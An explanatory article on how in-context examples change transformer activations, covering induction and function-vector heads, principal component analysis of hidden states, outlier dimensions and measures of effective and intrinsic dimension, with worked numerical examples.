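# Low-dimensional analysis of transformer activations under in-context learning

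## In-context learning and the activations it changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. In in-context learning, a model improves at a task because of examples or data in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. For instance, if the prompt lists a few English words with their opposites and then a new word, the model will usually supply the new word's opposite.

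Putting examples before a question changes the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the long vectors of numbers it computes for each token at every layer. A vector of several thousand numbers is hard to interpret by inspection, so researchers compress activations into a few dimensions, or sort them into a few clusters, and compare prompts with and without examples. What this comparison can reveal depends on how a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, carries information from the examples to the answer.

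### Zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot prompts

In-context learning drew wide attention with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks and classified prompts by their number of worked examples, or shots. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The paper left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the examples or recognises one from its training, and the term "in-context learning" covers both.

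Later models accept much longer prompts, so a many-shot prompt can hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by as much as 50.8 percentage points. The average gain over five classification datasets was 36.8 points for a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens. Two much stronger models of the time levelled off early on the one dataset where Bertsch and colleagues tried them, and part of their gain came from producing fewer invalid labels. But in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy first rose as the prompt grew and then fell below that of a prompt with no examples.

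A few-shot prompt demonstrates the task, but it also shows the format and the permitted answers, and it is longer than a zero-shot prompt. Any of these differences can change the activations.

### From the prompt to the next token

A good continuation of the prompt "hot cold big small wet" is "dry". If each word is one token, the model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each of the five tokens. It then passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

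Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention heads, which carry information between positions. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step, the vector at one position develops as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the summed output of that layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP. The activation after any layer is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added at that position. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

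At the position of "wet", an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to and including "wet". The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors at the same positions, transforms the average linearly and adds the result to the stream at "wet". Information flows only from left to right, so the activations at "hot" do not depend on the words that follow, while those at "wet" can depend on all four earlier words.

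After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the next token is predicted from this vector, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures activations at the last prompt token. In the middle layers, the activation at "wet" may not yet contain everything the answer depends on, because later heads can still fetch information from earlier positions.

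These vectors are large and there are many of them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 12,288 numbers at every position. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model, still has 32 layers of 32 heads each.

### Why the examples must act through activations

The model uses the same weights to process "hot cold big small wet" as it does to process "wet" alone. The residual stream at "wet" also starts from the same embedding in both runs, apart from any positional information. The MLPs process each position separately, so the four earlier words can affect the activations at "wet" only through attention.

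*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) defines a context vector, which measures how the context changes an attention layer's output. Let A(C, x) be the layer's output at the token x when the context C precedes it, and A(x) the output without that context. The context vector is the difference A(C, x) − A(x). If it were zero in every layer, the examples in C would have no effect.

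Dherin and colleagues also prove that a transformer layer's output with the examples present exactly equals its output without them once the first weight matrix of the MLP is changed in a particular way. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. In a ten-layer transformer that they trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶. The model's actual weights stay fixed as it processes the prompt. They stress that the hardware never carries out the update, which would have to be different for each query token. The equivalence may well be a useful way to think about in-context learning, but the activations are what a researcher can record during the run.

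### Previous-token heads and induction heads

For one kind of in-context learning, researchers can trace the route from earlier text to prediction step by step, at least in small models. Consider the four words "river lamp cloud river". Since "lamp" followed "river" the first time, it is a reasonable guess for the next word. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess:

1. A previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token before it. The stream at "lamp" now holds, besides "lamp" itself, the fact that "river" came just before.
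2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "river" computes a query that matches positions whose preceding token was "river". It finds "lamp", copies it, and so raises the score of "lamp" as the next token.

Together the two heads form an induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as shifting the keys by one token, which requires at least two layers of attention because the second head depends on what the first has written. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it works even on random sequences. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses such sequences to look for induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads gave an average attention of 0.3 or more to the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one, and a few reached 0.98.

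Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear in the same short, early window in which the models' use of context abruptly improves. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. They acknowledge that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as accuracy on a few-shot task.

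*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The outputs of function-vector heads carry a compact encoding of the task, closely related to a task vector (an activation that can make a model perform a task without examples). In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it sharply. When in-context learning was instead measured by the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, though the margin shrank as models grew.

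I think the two results are compatible once the measures are apart.

Copying helps with text that repeats itself, but "hot cold big small wet" contains no earlier "wet" to look up, so the answer has to come from something that represents the relation the pairs share. The distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads is not sharp. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of induction head, which copies whole words by meaning rather than token by token and contributes to tasks such as word-level translation.

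### Vectors, directions and subspaces

Low-dimensional analysis treats each activation as a point in space. For example, an activation with two entries, (2, 1), is the point two steps to the right and one step up. A direction is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives how far the activation extends along that direction: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection of the activation onto the direction is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the direction and cannot be recovered from the projection.

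A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In a room, for example, the two axes along the floor span a two-dimensional subspace, the floor itself. Projecting the point (2, 1, 5) onto the floor sets its height to zero, giving (2, 1, 0). The point (2, 1, −3) has the same projection. Similarly, two activations that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the thousands of dimensions the plot omits.

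Subspaces also help explain how one vector can hold so much information at once. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so different heads can write to different subspaces without interfering with one another.

### Readable, high-variance and used

People often confuse three different claims about activations: that someone can read a piece of information from them, that this information accounts for much of their variance (their spread around the average), and that the model uses it. For example, suppose that activations have three coordinates. The first ranges from −100 to 100 with prompt length, the second is 1 for English and −1 for French, and the third is 1 if the task is to give opposites and −1 if it is to translate. Suppose also that the later layers use only the third coordinate. A researcher can read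 length, language and task from these activations without error, but length accounts for nearly all the variance, and only the task coordinate affects the answer.

Real networks also show gaps between what can be decoded from activations and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects influenced the predicted count, but a linear probe (a linear map fitted to read a property from activations) could barely recover the count from them. In the final layers, the probe accurately recovered the count from activations that no longer influenced the output. Probe accuracy, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses a property.

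The output also doesn't always reflect what the activations contain. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example with two possible answers. The first always gets a score of 0, and the second gets −1 or −2 depending on which answer is correct. The model therefore always picks the first, even though the correct answer can always be determined from the second score.

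The directions of greatest variance can also be misleading in a language model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a graph-tracing task in which it had to name a valid next word, using prompts that linked the days of the week in a scrambled order. The two directions of greatest variance still showed the ordinary week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth, even though the model followed the new order well with enough context. The most prominent structure in a plot therefore need not match the task the model is performing, although this result does not prove that the model relies on the third and fourth directions.

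Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes removing or changing the information as the most common one. In activation patching, a researcher overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of saving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and patching it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change.

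Reading and patching activations both require access to a model's internals while it runs. Commercial services generally return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations. Nearly all of this research therefore uses open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone with suitable hardware run the model and record every layer. Developers can study their own closed models, as Anthropic did in the work on induction heads, but outsiders cannot repeat those measurements. Relying on open models often means studying smaller ones. The largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison has 7 billion weights, and the relative importance of the two kinds of head shifted with size even within the range they tested.

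## How principal component analysis is applied to activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until no variation is left. Researchers usually use the first two directions as the axes of a plot. The result depends heavily on which activations they include, what they subtract first and how they scale the coordinates.

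### Choosing the activations

To make a comparison, a researcher first chooses the prompt conditions, which are groups of prompts that share a controlled property. To study the effect of examples, the researcher might give a model the same 200 questions twice, first alone and then after ten worked examples. If the prompts with examples contained different questions, a difference between the two groups could come from the questions instead of the examples.

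The researcher then picks a layer and a token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) shows how much both choices matter. It used multiple-choice questions in which one of two answers, A or B, matched a behaviour such as refusing a request, and it took activations at the answer letter. Activations at an A always separated from activations at a B, whatever the two answers meant. In the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, answers that refused also separated from answers that did not, but this separation was absent at layer 9 and appeared suddenly at layer 10.

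Prompts with and without examples differ in length, so their positions do not line up one to one. Researchers can instead compare activations at the last token, where the model begins its answer. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took activations from this position to compare questions that need reasoning with questions that need recall.

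If a word occurs many times in a prompt, the researcher can keep every occurrence or average them. In the graph-tracing work, Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens and applied PCA to the averages, so a grid of 16 words gave 16 vectors. Averaging makes the arrangement of the words easier to see, but it hides how much the activations for a single word vary. A random walk also visits the middle of a grid more often than its edge, so the words in the middle are averaged over more occurrences. The grid in the plots came out wider in the middle, which Park and colleagues attribute to the frequency of the words.

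### From a stack of vectors to components

Suppose the researcher has collected N activations h₁, …, h_N, each a vector of d numbers. PCA then takes three steps:

1. Compute the mean activation, m = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ.
2. Subtract m from every activation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X, with N rows and d columns.
3. Take the singular value decomposition, X = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the principal directions v₁, v₂, …, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the data spread along each direction.

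The score of activation i on component k is

tᵢₖ = vₖ · (hᵢ − m)

and this number is the activation's coordinate on the kth axis of a plot. The squared scores on component k add up to sₖ², so the explained variance of that component is

sₖ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

A set of N activations has at most N − 1 components with any variance. Thirty activations of 4,096 numbers each give at most 29, and the first few will account for a visible share of the variance even if the data are noise, so researchers test the result against chance. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, because v and −v fit equally well. If few-shot prompts appear on the right of one plot and on the left of another, that flip alone does not indicate a difference in the activations. *EasySteer* (2025) presents software that changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. To set the sign, the software reverses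 the direction if examples of the wanted behaviour have a lower average score than the others.

### Scatter between and within conditions

PCA makes no use of condition labels. To see how much of the spread comes from the conditions, the researcher can split the total scatter, the summed squared distance of all activations from their mean. Let condition c contain n_c activations with mean m_c. Then

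Σ_c Σᵢ ‖h_ci − m‖² = Σ_c n_c ‖m_c − m‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ ‖h_ci − m_c‖².

The first term on the right is the scatter between conditions, and the second is the scatter within them. With two conditions, all the between-condition scatter lies on the line joining the two means. The first component aligns closely with this line only if the means are far apart compared with the scatter within the conditions.

Here is an example with two questions, A and B, each asked with and without examples. The activations have three coordinates:

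| Prompt | Activation | After centring | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, question A | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| Zero-shot, question B | (0, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| Few-shot, question A | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Few-shot, question B | (4, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | 2 | −1 |

The mean is (2, 0, 0). The squared scores sum to 16 on the first component and 4 on the second, so the singular values are 4 and 2, and the components explain 80% and 20% of the variance. The first component separates prompts by number of shots and the second by question. Splitting the total sum of squares by condition gives the same numbers here, with 16 between conditions and 4 within them.

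Now suppose the researcher centres each condition on its own mean, subtracting (0, 0, 0) from the zero-shot activations and (4, 0, 0) from the few-shot ones. The first component disappears and the questions account for all the variance. This is sensible for studying how questions are arranged within a condition, but it removes the average effect of the examples. If the researcher instead averages the activations within each condition before the PCA, only two points remain and the effect of the examples accounts for all the variance. The examples can therefore account for 0%, 80% or 100% of the variance in the same four activations, so an explained variance means little unless the averaging and centring are also reported.

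Hong and colleagues found that the difference between conditions dominated in their plots of reasoning and recall questions, where the first component alone captured most of the difference between the two means. Their conditions included whole datasets, such as grade-school mathematics problems for reasoning and factual questions for recall, which also differ in wording and format. They argue that such surface differences don't explain the result, because the same direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and answer formats.

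Unequal group sizes also reduce the between-condition scatter. Suppose there are 90 zero-shot and 10 few-shot prompts, with means 4 apart. The overall mean is 0.4 from the zero-shot mean and 3.6 from the few-shot mean, so the between-condition scatter is 90 × 0.4² + 10 × 3.6² = 144. With 50 prompts in each group, it would be 400. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres on the average of the class means, which puts the origin halfway between two groups regardless of their sizes. The larger group still supplies most of the within-condition scatter, so equal groups are better where possible.

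### When one coordinate takes nearly all the variance

Suppose the third coordinates of the four activations, in table order, are 10, −10, −10 and 10 instead of zero. Their squares add 400 to the scatter, which rises from 20 to 420. The third coordinate now accounts for 95% of the variance and becomes the first component. Because it averages zero in both conditions, the mean few-shot activation is still 4 away from the mean zero-shot one, but this difference drops from 80% of the variance to just under 4%. A two-component plot would still show the difference on its second axis, but another coordinate of this kind would move it to the third component, which the plot omits.

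In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" often dominated measures of similarity between activations. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. When they removed that dimension, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities. The rogue dimensions tended to take unusual values at the first token of a text or at full stops, so a similarity score could depend mainly on punctuation and position.

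*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related pattern in newer models. A massive activation is a very large value at a particular coordinate and token, in some cases 100,000 times larger than other values. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, massive activations appear in two fixed coordinates out of thousands, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly constant across texts. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise at one layer and the residual stream carries them through later layers.

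A nearly constant value can add to the variance because only a few tokens have it. Suppose one token in 128 lies 100 times as far from the mean of the other tokens as those tokens typically do. The direction from that mean to the outlying token then accounts for about 99% of the total variance, and the first component points along it. This component mainly separates starting tokens from all others, a comparison the researcher never intended to make.

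Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in the middle layers of several open models. They computed the first component's share of the variance on passages of up to 128 tokens, with and without the first token of each passage:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
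| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token fixes the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but barely changes the result for Qwen or Pythia. In Llama, the fix depends on the special marker that software normally adds at the start of the text. When Delisle and Tan left this marker out, the first component still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token. For Qwen3-8B-Base, they filtered activations by size instead of position, and dropping the largest 0.8% at layer 7 cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23.

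Whether these large values affect a study of in-context learning depends on which token positions it uses. If the researcher uses only the last token of each prompt, the data exclude the starting token, and centring removes any large value that is the same at every last token. Averaging over whole prompts is riskier. If one coordinate is 1,000 at the starting token and zero elsewhere, its average is 50 over a 20-token zero-shot prompt and 2.5 over a 400-token few-shot prompt. The plot would then clearly separate the two conditions only because one set of prompts is longer.

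### What standardising or removing outliers costs

One remedy for rogue coordinates is to standardise the activations by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by measuring how well similarities between activations then matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best and helped in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean, which PCA does anyway, helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates also vary a great deal.

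In the small example, standardising stops the outlier from dominating but also removes the difference in scale between the other two coordinates. The three coordinates have standard deviations of 2, 1 and 10. After division, every entry is 1 or −1 and each coordinate takes a third of the variance. The effect of the examples therefore accounts for a third, compared with 80% before the outlier was added. Because the three variances are equal, PCA cannot rank one direction above another, and the axes it returns are arbitrary. In a real model, standardising gives a coordinate that holds only faint noise the same weight as one that holds a strong signal. Park and colleagues repeated part of their graph-tracing analysis on standardised activations and found similar but noisier results.

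The effect of standardising varies with the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the ranking of similarities in Llama 2 before and after standardising. The rank correlation was about 0.96 for one set of English sentences and 0.65 for another.

The researcher can also delete the leading components. In the example with the outlier, deleting the first component restores the 80–20 split, but in the original example it would delete the effect of the in-context examples. Deleting components does not always help. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven and still got a poor match with human ratings in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing any other number made no significant difference in GPT-2 either.

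Removing outlier coordinates from the data before analysis does not change the model, but the analysis may then omit something its predictions depend on. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates one at a time and found that those dominating similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect on predictions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that zeroing a model's last-layer outlier coordinates together changed predictions greatly, while zeroing a similar number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The outlier coordinates favoured very common words such as "the" and "in". The studies used different models and removed different sets of coordinates, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the later study makes it hard to treat outliers as mere noise.

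Massive activations also seem to act like a constant built into the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that setting them to zero severely damages a model, whereas replacing them with their average does little harm, and *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* describes them as implicit parameters. This supports leaving them out of an analysis of how prompts differ, since a constant can't explain a difference.

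Future models may not have these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models of 160 and 290 million weights a separate channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared inside it. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-weight model in which a different optimizer (the rule that updates weights during training) prevented the usual outliers. Both results can hold because the first concerns a change in architecture and the second a change in training.

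For now, it is probably safest to run the analysis with and without the outliers and report both results, because a single figure for total variance explained can be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

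### One basis for all conditions, or one for each

In the worked example, the researcher pooled the zero-shot and few-shot activations and fitted one set of directions to them, called a joint basis. Every activation then has coordinates on the same axes, so the distance between the conditions is visible.

Fitting a separate PCA to each condition removes the shift between them, because each fit subtracts its own mean. In the original example, each condition has only one component, (0, 1, 0), which explains 100% of its variance, and the two plots look identical even though the conditions are 4 apart. Using the zero-shot basis for both conditions does not recover the shift, because the few-shot activations have moved in a direction along which the zero-shot activations do not vary.

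Fitting separate bases helps show whether examples change the shape of the activations as well as moving them. Suppose that the few-shot activations were (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). The questions would then differ along the second coordinate without examples and along the third with them. Separate fits show this change because their leading directions are at right angles. In a joint fit, the shift accounts for 80% of the variance and the other two directions for 10% each, so a plot of two components could not show both of those directions. Because "component 1" refers to a different direction in each separate fit, it is a mistake to compare it across fits by name alone.

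*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) offers a method between the two. It takes a target dataset and a background dataset, and looks for directions v with a large variance λ_X(v) in the target and a small variance λ_Y(v) in the background. In practice it ranks directions by

λ_X(v) − α λ_Y(v)

where the researcher chooses α, the penalty on background variance. With few-shot activations as the target and zero-shot ones as the background, the method would pick out the third coordinate in the example just given. An outlier coordinate that varies equally in both conditions would cancel at α = 1. But the variances are measured around each dataset's own mean, so contrastive PCA also misses a pure shift. In the original example, where examples moved the activations without changing their shape, it would find nothing.

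### Raw activations and paired differences

When the same questions appear in both conditions, the researcher can subtract each question's zero-shot activation from its few-shot activation. In the original example, both differences are (4, 0, 0), because the subtraction cancels whatever made question A differ from question B and leaves the effect of the examples.

PCA on the differences fails here because centring subtracts their mean, (4, 0, 0), and leaves only zeros. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the general point that if every pair differs by the same vector, the mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly, but the first component of the differences is undefined because they do not vary. PCA on the raw activations returns the direction of greatest variance, which need not be the one that separates the pairs.

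*EasySteer* includes a variant that avoids the problem. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and then applies PCA to all the resulting vectors. In the example, this gives (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), each twice, so the first component points along the effect of the in-context examples.

Subtracting a question's activation without examples from its activation with examples removes only what the two have in common. If question A has a third coordinate of 10 in both cases, the subtraction removes it. With the third coordinates used earlier, question A goes from 10 to −10 and question B from −10 to 10, so the differences are (4, 0, −20) and (4, 0, 20). Their mean is still (4, 0, 0), but the third coordinate now accounts for 96% of the variance in the midpoint method. The mean of the differences is therefore better for measuring the average effect, while PCA is more useful for finding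 how the effect varies from question to question. Neither method can separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

### Studies of prompt framing and style

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) applies the same procedure to the framing of prompts rather than to examples. The researchers wrote each of 653 scenarios in six versions, one plain and five that framed the same concern differently, for example as clinical documentation or a request within an institution. They recorded activations from open models of up to 9 billion weights and plotted them with PCA. In Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, the documentation prompts were visibly separate, while other framings overlapped considerably.

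Bedoui and colleagues call these plots exploratory, and their design choices give good reasons for caution. They took the activations from the last token of the model's response, so a gap between framings may reflect what the model had already written. They also plotted layers where probes could read the model's behaviour well, which may not be typical layers. Differences in wording could also explain a gap. A typical base prompt begins "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled lately", and most of the other versions keep this sentence nearly intact, but the documentation version begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty", which changes both the vocabulary and the grammatical person.

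Their own probing results suggest that wording matters a lot. Probes predicted the type of response from activations with a balanced accuracy of about 0.73 to 0.83 on a framing excluded from training. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the prompt reached 0.89 to 0.94. The comparison somewhat favors the word-based classifier, which does not appear to have been tested on an unseen framing. Still, it shows that a visible gap between framings could reflect vocabulary alone. Since each scenario appears in all six versions, subtracting each scenario's mean before the PCA would at least remove differences in subject matter.

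In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave a model a single prompt, sampled 30 different responses, and averaged the penultimate layer's activations over the tokens of each response. PCA on the 30 averages gave two components. Because every response came from the same prompt, the components describe how the model's answers to that prompt vary. To interpret a component, they pushed the activations along it in both directions while the model wrote new text, and had a second language model name the difference in style.

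Mallavarapu and Gu then compared these labels with the aspects of style, such as formality, that annotators said they would like to control for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched a requested aspect. People who read the texts from the two ends of a component judged its label accurate in 75.6% of ratings. PCA on embeddings of the text alone had a match rate of only 38.4%, and its components mostly followed response length and shared vocabulary. This is decent evidence that the activations add something, but Mallavarapu and Gu did not control for length or formatting in the activations either, and they acknowledge that some components may partly reflect them.

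The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the components matched. The model's leading components mainly reflected the structure and format of its answers. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that variation in style may lie in later components, which they did not examine.

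## Other ways to measure the shape of activations

PCA describes activations by straight directions ranked by variance. It is poorly suited to some questions about in-context examples, such as whether the activations lie on a curved surface or whether prompts with the same answer have become more alike. Researchers use several other methods for these questions, each of which discards something that PCA keeps.

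### Effective dimension

The participation ratio turns the variances of all the principal components into a single number. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If D components have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is D. In the earlier case of two questions asked with and without examples, the squared scores summed to 16 on the first component and 4 on the second, so the ratio is (16 + 4)² / (16² + 4²) = 400/272, or about 1.5. Adding the outlier coordinate, whose squares sum to 400, lowers the ratio to 1.1, even though the activations now vary in three directions instead of two. Standardising the three coordinates raises it to 3.

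The ratio doesn't identify the directions in which the activations vary, so two prompt conditions can have the same ratio and share no directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies the ratio to text embeddings, points out that the ratio for pooled data is not the sum of the ratios within and between groups. In the original example, the activations vary in one direction within each condition and the two means differ in one direction. The ratios within and between conditions are both 1, but the pooled ratio is 1.5.

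The number of prompts matters too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate from P inputs and Q recorded coordinates is approximately

1/PR_estimated ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

when all three quantities are large and the activations have similar lengths. Suppose that the true value is 50 and the model has 4,096 coordinates. Fifty prompts would give an estimate of about 25, and 500 prompts about 45. A researcher who compared 50 zero-shot prompts with 500 few-shot ones could therefore conclude that examples nearly double the dimension when they have no effect on it.

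Chun and colleagues derive a corrected estimate of dimension by leaving out the terms in which the same input or coordinate appears twice. They tested it on a Llama 3 model with sentences in nine languages, using the activation at each sentence's last token. With a tenth of the 483 sentences per language, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer, but it still correctly showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Using equal numbers of prompts therefore makes a comparison much safer, even without the correction.

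### Intrinsic dimension

Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 because they vary equally in two directions. But their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, is 1 because the angle alone locates each point.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate this number from the distances between neighbouring points. Their method, TwoNN, has three steps:

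1. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Find the dimension d for which the formula F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d) best fits the share of points whose ratio is at most μ.

The formula follows from the fact that, in d dimensions, the volume within a distance r of a point is proportional to r^d. When d is large, a small increase in distance takes in many more points, so the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. Because half the ratios lie below the median, d can be estimated quickly as log 2 / log μ_median. A median ratio of 1.41 means about 2 dimensions, and 1.07 means about 10.

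TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. It requires the density of points to be roughly constant only out to each point's second neighbour, so curvature and uneven density have little effect on it. Noise is a bigger problem. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 other directions to a flat plane. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose with more, because neighbours were then so close together that the noise made up much of the distance between them. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

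In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) used TwoNN to measure how the number of in-context examples affects the intrinsic dimension of activations. They gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B between 0 and 20 examples on three question-answering and inference datasets. For each number of examples, they took last-token activations from 5,000 prompts. The intrinsic dimension fluctuated or rose up to about 5 to 10 examples and then levelled off or fell. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, it peaked at or near the number of examples that gave the best accuracy.

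The number of prompts was the same throughout, so sample size cannot explain the pattern. Janapati and Ji also suspected that prompts sharing examples might look artificially similar, but the plateau remained when they used each example in only one prompt. They suggest that once the model has identified the task, different questions produce more similar activations. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Six cases are also few for a rule about how many examples to use.

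They also found that fine-tuned models, whose weights had been trained on the task, had a lower intrinsic dimension than models given examples. They note that *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024), which measured the intrinsic dimension of question-answering prompts at each layer, generally found the opposite. That study used 16 neighbours instead of two, so part of the disagreement may come from measuring at different scales.

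### The straightness of a path through the prompt

Neither kind of dimension depends on the order of the activations. But a prompt is a sequence, and at any layer its activations form a path with one point per token. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply this path turns. If x_k is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature at that point is the angle between v_k and v_{k+1}. A straight path gives 0°, and a right-angled turn gives 90°. Unrelated points in a space of thousands of dimensions give about 120°, because each step away from a point tends to undo part of the step that led to it.

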